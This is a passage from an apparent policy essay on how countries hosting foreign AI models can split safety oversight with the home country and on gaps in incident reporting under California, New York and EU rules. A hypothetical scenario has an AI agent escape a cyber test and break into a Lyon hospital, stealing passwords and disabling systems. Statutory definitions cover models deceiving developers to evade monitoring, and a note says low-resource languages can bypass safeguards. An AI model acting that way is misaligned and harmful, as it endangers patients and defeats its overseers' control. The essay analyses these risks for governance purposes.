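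The Boeing 737 MAX is the main exception. China had more of the aircraft than most countries and grounded them first. But 157 people had just died, the danger was easy to understand, and each airline knew which of its aircraft to ground. A host will rarely have such clear evidence about an AI model.

These cases also make host countries look more willing to withdraw recognition than they are, because they include only withdrawals that happened. Regulators that consider withdrawing recognition but back down seldom disclose it.

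### A host that runs on one model

Suppose most of B's hospitals use Tern's model to summarise patient records and check prescriptions, and many firms there use it for software and accounts. B then learns that A's safety agency has stopped testing Tern's updates.

B has options between doing nothing and switching the model off. It could stop relying on A's agency and test the updates itself, if it has the staff. It could also suspend only the most dangerous use, as the United States suspended raw beef but not ham. For example, hospitals might keep using the model for summaries while pharmacists checked prescriptions themselves.

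If B does need to switch the model off, the cost depends mostly on how quickly it can replace it. Let *d* be the cost of each day without a replacement, and *t* the number of days the switch takes. Withdrawal makes sense when the harm it prevents, *h*, is greater than the disruption:

*h* > *d* × *t*

If B needs 90 days to switch to another model and loses $2 million a day during the switch, withdrawal costs $180 million. B would then tolerate a flaw that it expected to cause $50 million of harm, and Tern could work that out. If the hospitals had already tested a second model and could switch in five days, withdrawal would cost $10 million, and B's threat to withdraw over the same flaw would be believable. Keeping the second model ready might cost B $15 million a year, even if B never used it.

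The second model also has to be independent of the first. If it came from another company in A, the same weak agency would oversee it, and an export ban like the one in June 2026 could stop both at once. A model that B's hospitals can run on their own computers would be safer in this respect, but B would have to test and maintain it.

Even a believable threat might not change much in A. If B accounts for 1 percent of Tern's revenue, Tern may prefer to leave B. B would have more influence if several hosts withdrew together and announced the same conditions for returning, as EASA announced its conditions for the MAX. A could also retaliate, for instance by restricting B's access to other models.

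B could make withdrawal politically easier by letting its recognition of A's oversight expire every two years unless officials renewed it. Officials would then have to defend keeping it, whereas the Commission has been able to keep its American data decision by doing nothing. But an expiry date gives politicians something to bargain with, as Switzerland found. B should therefore publish the safety grounds for refusing renewal before the first deadline, so that Tern and A can tell whether B is worried about the model or wants a better trade deal.

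## Which safety tasks could a host leave to the home country?

A host that depends on a foreign model may find it very hard to stop relying on the home country later, so it should choose carefully which tasks to hand over at the start. It can decide separately for each task. The SEC let Swiss banks follow Swiss rules on record keeping but kept its own rules on fraud, and country B could divide the oversight of Tern in the same way.

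### The case for leaving most of it to country A

People in the home and host countries use much the same model. If it can explain how to make a nerve agent in San Francisco, it can also do so in Nairobi, so one good test for this ability is enough for everyone.

Few people can run such a test, so Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* that regulators should reuse each other's results. Testers would state in every evaluation report which version of the model they examined, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the work was good enough "without commissioning a duplicate exercise". This falls short of mutual recognition, because each regulator still makes its own decision. Christoph also accepts that a country with ambitions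 in AI may prefer to pay for its own testing to build expertise.

Testing also creates a security risk. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as Kodama and Chen explain, testers may need a version of the model with few safeguards, and may need to see its internal activity, as far as security allows. Every government with that kind of access is another place where a spy could get it. Suppose each testing laboratory has a 1 percent chance of a serious leak each year. With one laboratory, the yearly risk is 1 percent. With sixty, the chance of at least one leak is:

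1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

The calculation assumes that the laboratories are equally careful and that their leaks are unrelated. The real figures are unknown, but the White House gave security as one reason for opposing wider access to Mythos.

### The case for checking everything in country B

CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues against depending on anyone else's permission. The EU had to ask a private company for access to Mythos, and the Fable 5 shutdown happened with "absolutely no European say at all". CEPS therefore wants the AI Office to run its own tests of hacking ability.

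AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026) reports a June speech in which Carney argued that Canada depended too much on foreign suppliers and that others could use AI against Canadians. He was talking more about data and economic pressure than about safety tests. But a home government that might use AI to pressure a host country is not an ideal judge of what the host needs to know about that AI.

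Testers in different countries may also all make the same mistake. Suppose testers in A and in a third country, C, each miss a dangerous ability in one model out of ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in only one model out of a hundred. But if C's testers reuse A's questions, they may miss nearly everything A's testers missed, and the second test would add almost nothing. Christoph, who wants more reuse, concedes that different methods can find risks that a single one would overlook, and proposes a common format for reports instead of a common method.

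Full host oversight would be expensive. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the Code called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the AI Act, along with much higher pay and faster hiring. When enforcement began in August 2026, Fortune counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. If the EU struggles to find enough staff, Kenya or Portugal probably can't staff full oversight alone.

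The two cases are mostly about different tasks. The shortage of experts and the risk of leaks are good reasons not to repeat a biological weapons test in sixty countries. They hardly apply to checking whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, which a Swahili-speaking nurse can do with an ordinary customer account. For each task, B should therefore ask whether the risk is the same in both countries, whether B can check A's work, and whether A has a reason to withhold results or overrule B.

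### Protecting the weights

B could leave it to A to check that Tern's model weights are protected from theft. Someone who stole them could run the model anywhere without Tern's safeguards, so a theft would endanger B as much as A. Because the weights are valuable to its economy and useful to its rivals, A has strong reasons to prevent this. B would gain little by checking Tern's defences itself, and those defences would be less secure if sixty governments had the plans for them.

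Companies that sign the Code must protect their models at least against insiders and criminal groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good hacking infrastructure. It also mentions other attackers the company expects, but its minimum does not cover foreign intelligence services. A's security agencies are much better placed than B's to help defend against those.

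B can therefore leave this task to A, unless Tern keeps a copy of the weights in a data centre in B. But B still needs to hear about any theft. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a gang could probably copy Tern's best model without Tern having to report it to California. The Code requires a report of such a theft to the AI Office within five days.

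### Testing for dangerous abilities

The danger is mostly the same in both countries. A recipe for a nerve agent works everywhere, but B's power stations may run on old software that A's testers have never seen.

B could re-test some of the results if it had the staff and access. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, according to Kodama and Chen, but that is not long for a team starting from nothing.

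A also has reasons to withhold results. The US government's cyber assessments are classified, and SB 53 lets developers remove information from their published reports to protect US national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. B may therefore learn that Tern tested for biological weapons but not what the testers found.

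Outside evaluators can't easily make up for this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation if they report a danger. An evaluator that upset Tern could lose its next contract.

B's own tests would have limits too. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's best testers, thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. So B would gain more from a second opinion than from replacing A's judgement with its own.

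B could leave these tests to A if A showed the full results to a few people in B with security clearance, named the exact version it tested, and told B when its testers disagreed with Tern. Somebody independent of A would also have to repeat the most important tests using different methods.

### Local languages and local law

Suppose Tern's model refuses 99 percent of dangerous medical requests in English but only 90 percent in Portuguese. A Brazilian patient who makes such a request in Portuguese is ten times as likely to get a dangerous answer as someone who makes it in English, and A's testers may never notice. SB 53 requires a developer to list the languages a model supports but doesn't require it to test the safeguards in those languages.

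A also has little reason to know B's law. If only a doctor may change a prescription in B, somebody in B has to check that Tern's model does not change one for a receptionist. B can run these tests cheaply and without secret access, so it should keep this task.

B's results could also be useful to A. A request in Swahili might get past safeguards that block the same request in English, and anyone in A with a translation app could get around them this way. A small host could therefore offer its language tests in exchange for A's results on biological weapons.

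### Hearing about incidents

When an incident happens in B, B's hospitals suffer the harm, and A may not count that harm as serious. Victims and the police can tell B something about the incident, but they may not know that AI was involved. A may keep reports secret to protect an investigation, a company or its own security.

The Institute for Law & AI identifies another gap in SB 53. A company that discovers a specific and substantial danger does not have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services until it becomes a critical safety incident. B should therefore keep this task by requiring developers to report such dangers to it directly.

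### Use inside the company

An agent that escapes from Tern's laboratory can attack computers in B as easily as computers in A. But B has no right to enter the laboratory, and it can learn little from using the finished model about what Tern does with the next one.

A can also withhold what it learns. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to restrict developers' summaries of internal risks to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets officials pass on incident reports does not mention these summaries. From January 2027, however, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the state's AI office share such summaries with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. New York also requires developers to get the office's agreement to send summaries less often than every three months, whereas California lets developers set any reasonable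 schedule themselves.

B has little choice but to leave this task to A. It should rely on A only if A can inspect the laboratory and will tell B about serious problems. If A can't or won't, B can't simply take over the task, although it could take over tests in Portuguese. B should then assume that nobody is doing the job and be more careful about where it uses Tern's models.

### Stopping and restarting a model

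A and B will often disagree about when to stop a model. If B's hospitals depend on the model and A's do not, a sudden shutdown will do more harm in B. If the model fails mainly in B's language, A has little reason to act.

B should never need A's permission to stop a model. It should also decide for itself when to let the model back, as Europe did with the 737 MAX. Under this arrangement, the model runs in B only while neither country objects. That probably means more interruptions, but B can limit the disruption by using measures less drastic than a full shutdown. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends keeping the option of reducing what a system can do or returning to an earlier version.

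B has limited power to stop people from using a model or to keep it available. It can order Tern to stop serving customers but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. CEPS notes that Italy quickly banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app after its launch in January 2025, but anyone could still download the model's weights. If A orders a shutdown, as the US government did in June 2026, B has no legal way to turn the model back on and can only have a replacement ready.

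### Leave, leave on conditions, or keep

The table sorts the six tasks by the answers to the three questions. This sorting is an inference, and no regulator or law has adopted it.

| Task | Is the risk the same? | Can B check the work? | Does A have reason to withhold or override? | What B should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Yes | Hardly, and wide checking would weaken security | Little | Leave, but require notice of theft |
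| Testing for dangerous abilities | Mostly | Partly, with experts and access | Yes, for national security | Leave on conditions |
| Overseeing internal deployment | Largely, since an escaped agent can attack anyone | No, unless A helps | Yes | Leave on conditions |
| Safeguards in local languages and under local law | No | Yes, cheaply | Little, but also little reason to do the work | Keep |
| Receiving incident reports | No | Partly, through victims and police | Yes | Keep |
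| Suspending or restoring service | No | Yes, for what happens in B | Yes | Keep, and prepare a replacement |

A country with a strong testing institute, such as Britain, could reasonably keep more tasks for itself. Someone who expected A to behave badly would also move tests for dangerous abilities into the last group. But any host would find it hard to justify moving incident reports into the first group.

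### An agent breaks into a hospital

Suppose A is the United States and B is France. Tern is based in California, has signed the EU's Code, and trains models large enough for the American state laws to apply. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that one of its agents has escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the computer network of a hospital in Lyon. The agent copied staff passwords and shut down the appointment system. The hospital restored the system from a backup, and no patients were harmed. The agent runs on a model that Tern already sells in New York and the EU.

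SB 53 gives Tern 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but first the event has to be one. The law lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which probably means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
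- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke deception.

The Lyon attack fits none of them. Tern lost control of its agent, but nobody was injured, so Tern does not have to report the attack to California.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they decide that one has happened or have enough facts to reasonably believe it. Although this sounds much stricter than California's rule, the 72 hours never begin either, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines such an incident in nearly the same words as California's law.

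The Code requires Tern to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. Tern has five days from learning that its model was involved, so the report is due by 6 March. Tern would have only two days if the model had caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but the hospital had a backup.

The EU learns of the attack only because it has its own reporting rule. Tern must tell the AI Office, and national authorities where required, what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what Tern is doing about it. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

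Small changes in the story make a large difference to who hears and when:

| What happened in Lyon | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital recovers and nobody suffers an injury | No report required | No report required | 6 March |
| The agent also deceived Tern in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 16 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 6 March |
| The attack injured a patient, but the danger has passed | 16 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 6 March |
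| The attack injured a patient, and others could die at any moment | 2 March, 9 a.m. | 2 March, 9 a.m. | 6 March |
| Nobody suffers an injury, but the hospital's operations suffer serious and irreversible disruption | No report required | No report required | 3 March |

The American deadlines are shorter when lives are in danger. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states give the developer 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority. The Code calls for reporting "without undue delay", but its fixed deadline for this attack is still five days.

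The 24-hour rule has an odd gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and losing control of a model usually counts as one only after someone has been injured. Suppose the agent has switched off the alarms in the intensive care ward, but no patient has been harmed yet. Any sensible company would ring Lyon immediately, but the two statutes as written probably do not require it to ring anyone unless the agent also deceived Tern in the way the law describes.

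The rule also leaves it unclear whom Tern should call. The authority must suit "the nature of that incident", and the statutes give police and public safety agencies "with jurisdiction" as examples. Neither statute mentions foreign authorities, so Tern could argue that it complied by calling the FBI, even though the French police would seem an obvious choice.

The later reports do not reliably reach France either. California's go to its Office of Emergency Services, which has no stated power to forward them abroad. New York's office can send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that could cover a French ministry. The law's suggested factors for that decision are how severe the incident is, whether the danger continues and whether governments need to coordinate, but the office is free to keep the report to itself.

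If the agent ran on an unreleased model, even fewer people might hear. The RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that Tern kept in California. In the EU, Tern could argue that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing applied.

If the hospital were in Nairobi, Kenya's government would have no right to a report under any of the three sets of rules. The Code's reporting measures are not limited to incidents in the EU, so Tern may have to tell the AI Office about the attack, although it could argue that a European law protects only Europeans. The AI Office would have to keep the report confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. That article lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with it, so Kenya would do well to ask for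 one. Without an agreement, the hospital might never find out why its appointment system failed.

The Straits Times reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November 2026 there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. If people directed a Californian model in that attack, SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report, because they were supervising the model and its developer had not lost control of it. The Code can require a report even if a model was only indirectly involved in a serious breach, but Britain is no longer in the EU.

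B could require a copy of every report that Tern sends to A about an incident affecting B, just as New York requires copies of federal incident reports. But this requirement would have produced no reports in the original Lyon case, because Tern owed no report to either American state. B also needs its own definition of a serious incident and its own reporting deadline.

### What can a country without testers do?

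Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models. Such a country can still require by law that someone answer its questions. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a local representative. A company qualifies as large if, for example, a million people in Korea use its service on an average day.

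The representative submits information on how the company manages the safety of its most powerful models, among other tasks. If the representative breaks these duties, the law treats the company as having broken them. Korean officials therefore don't have to work out which part of a foreign group to write to.

A representative knows only what headquarters passes on, and doesn't help anyone understand the answers. The highest fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won (about $20,000), so a company could easily afford to ignore the rule. The EU has a similar rule, but CEPS argues that it has little effect on a model that anyone can download and copy. If Kenya copied the Korean rule, it would need a lower threshold, because its hospitals could depend on a model long before a million Kenyans used it every day.

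Several countries could also test models together. If ten countries each sent ten experts to one laboratory, they would have the 100 people that the Code's drafters wanted for the AI Office's safety unit. Sharing would also reduce the security risk. In the earlier calculation, replacing sixty national laboratories with six shared ones cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 45 percent to about 6 percent.

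Canada's government hopes for something broader, "a coalition of aligned democracies" that pool research, talent, computing power and procurement, according to Newswav's *Canada PM issues warning over AI and lays out strategy*. The coalition is meant to offer an alternative to the dominant AI companies, but joint purchasing could also help with testing. Tern might refuse to show Portugal its unreleased model, but it would find it harder to refuse ten governments that buy its services together.

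Even a shared laboratory would need Tern's cooperation, and A could still block access with an export control. The laboratory's members would have to agree on what to test first. If a model were due to launch in two weeks, Portugal might want tests in Portuguese while Japan wanted tests against Japanese power stations. Each government would still have to decide what to do with the results.

The cheapest option is to use a third country's results. CEPS, for example, quoted the British institute's results on Mythos, and a government could start from the same public report. But the report would include only what Britain chose to publish about the version it tested, and Britain had no reason to test what mattered most to Kenya. Britain could also lose access to American models, because it has no legal right to test them. A host should therefore ask Britain the same three questions it asks the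 home country.

### Common standards and new institutions

A host country could use another country's test results more easily if testers agreed on what a report must contain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could help them agree. Its members include Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Christoph wants the members to agree on minimum contents for an evaluation report, which would not require them to agree on how safe a model should be. Britain coordinates the network in 2026 and has promised to publish best practice.

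Through the network, Kenya could learn from experienced testers and try to influence common methods. The network can't force a developer to hand over a model or a government to share a secret result. China is not among the members Christoph lists, so the network is less useful to a country whose hospitals run Chinese models. Qiao and colleagues also call for evaluations that different countries can compare and review. Their report had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, so Chinese companies have at least some interest in this.

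The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, deals more directly with incidents. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In the Lyon case, a signatory might warn France before any law required it to, but France could not penalize the company for waiting a month.

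Britain wants a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. The British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Its great advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China, the two main home countries, both belong to the G20. It is still only a proposal, and because both countries would have to agree, it may end up with very general promises. Kenya is not a G20 member, although the African Union is. To help Kenya, the compact would have to require developers to warn the country where an incident happens, whether or not that country had signed.

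Canada is pressing for a permanent institution called the Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts by September (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said a global board was needed "very quickly" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

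The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body cannot bind its members, but it reviews how well they carry out agreed financial reforms and publishes the results. If the new board did the same for AI, its experts could visit A's safety agency and report on whether it really inspects developers. B could use that report without sending its own team.

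The board does not exist yet, and A would have to let the visitors in for a review. The United States has shown little enthusiasm for international oversight. When Canada and 19 other countries called at the United Nations in September for stronger oversight of AI, the American government was rejecting any push to regulate the technology, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). A board without the United States could still compare test results and train officials from smaller countries, but it couldn't inspect the American agencies that most hosts would rely on.
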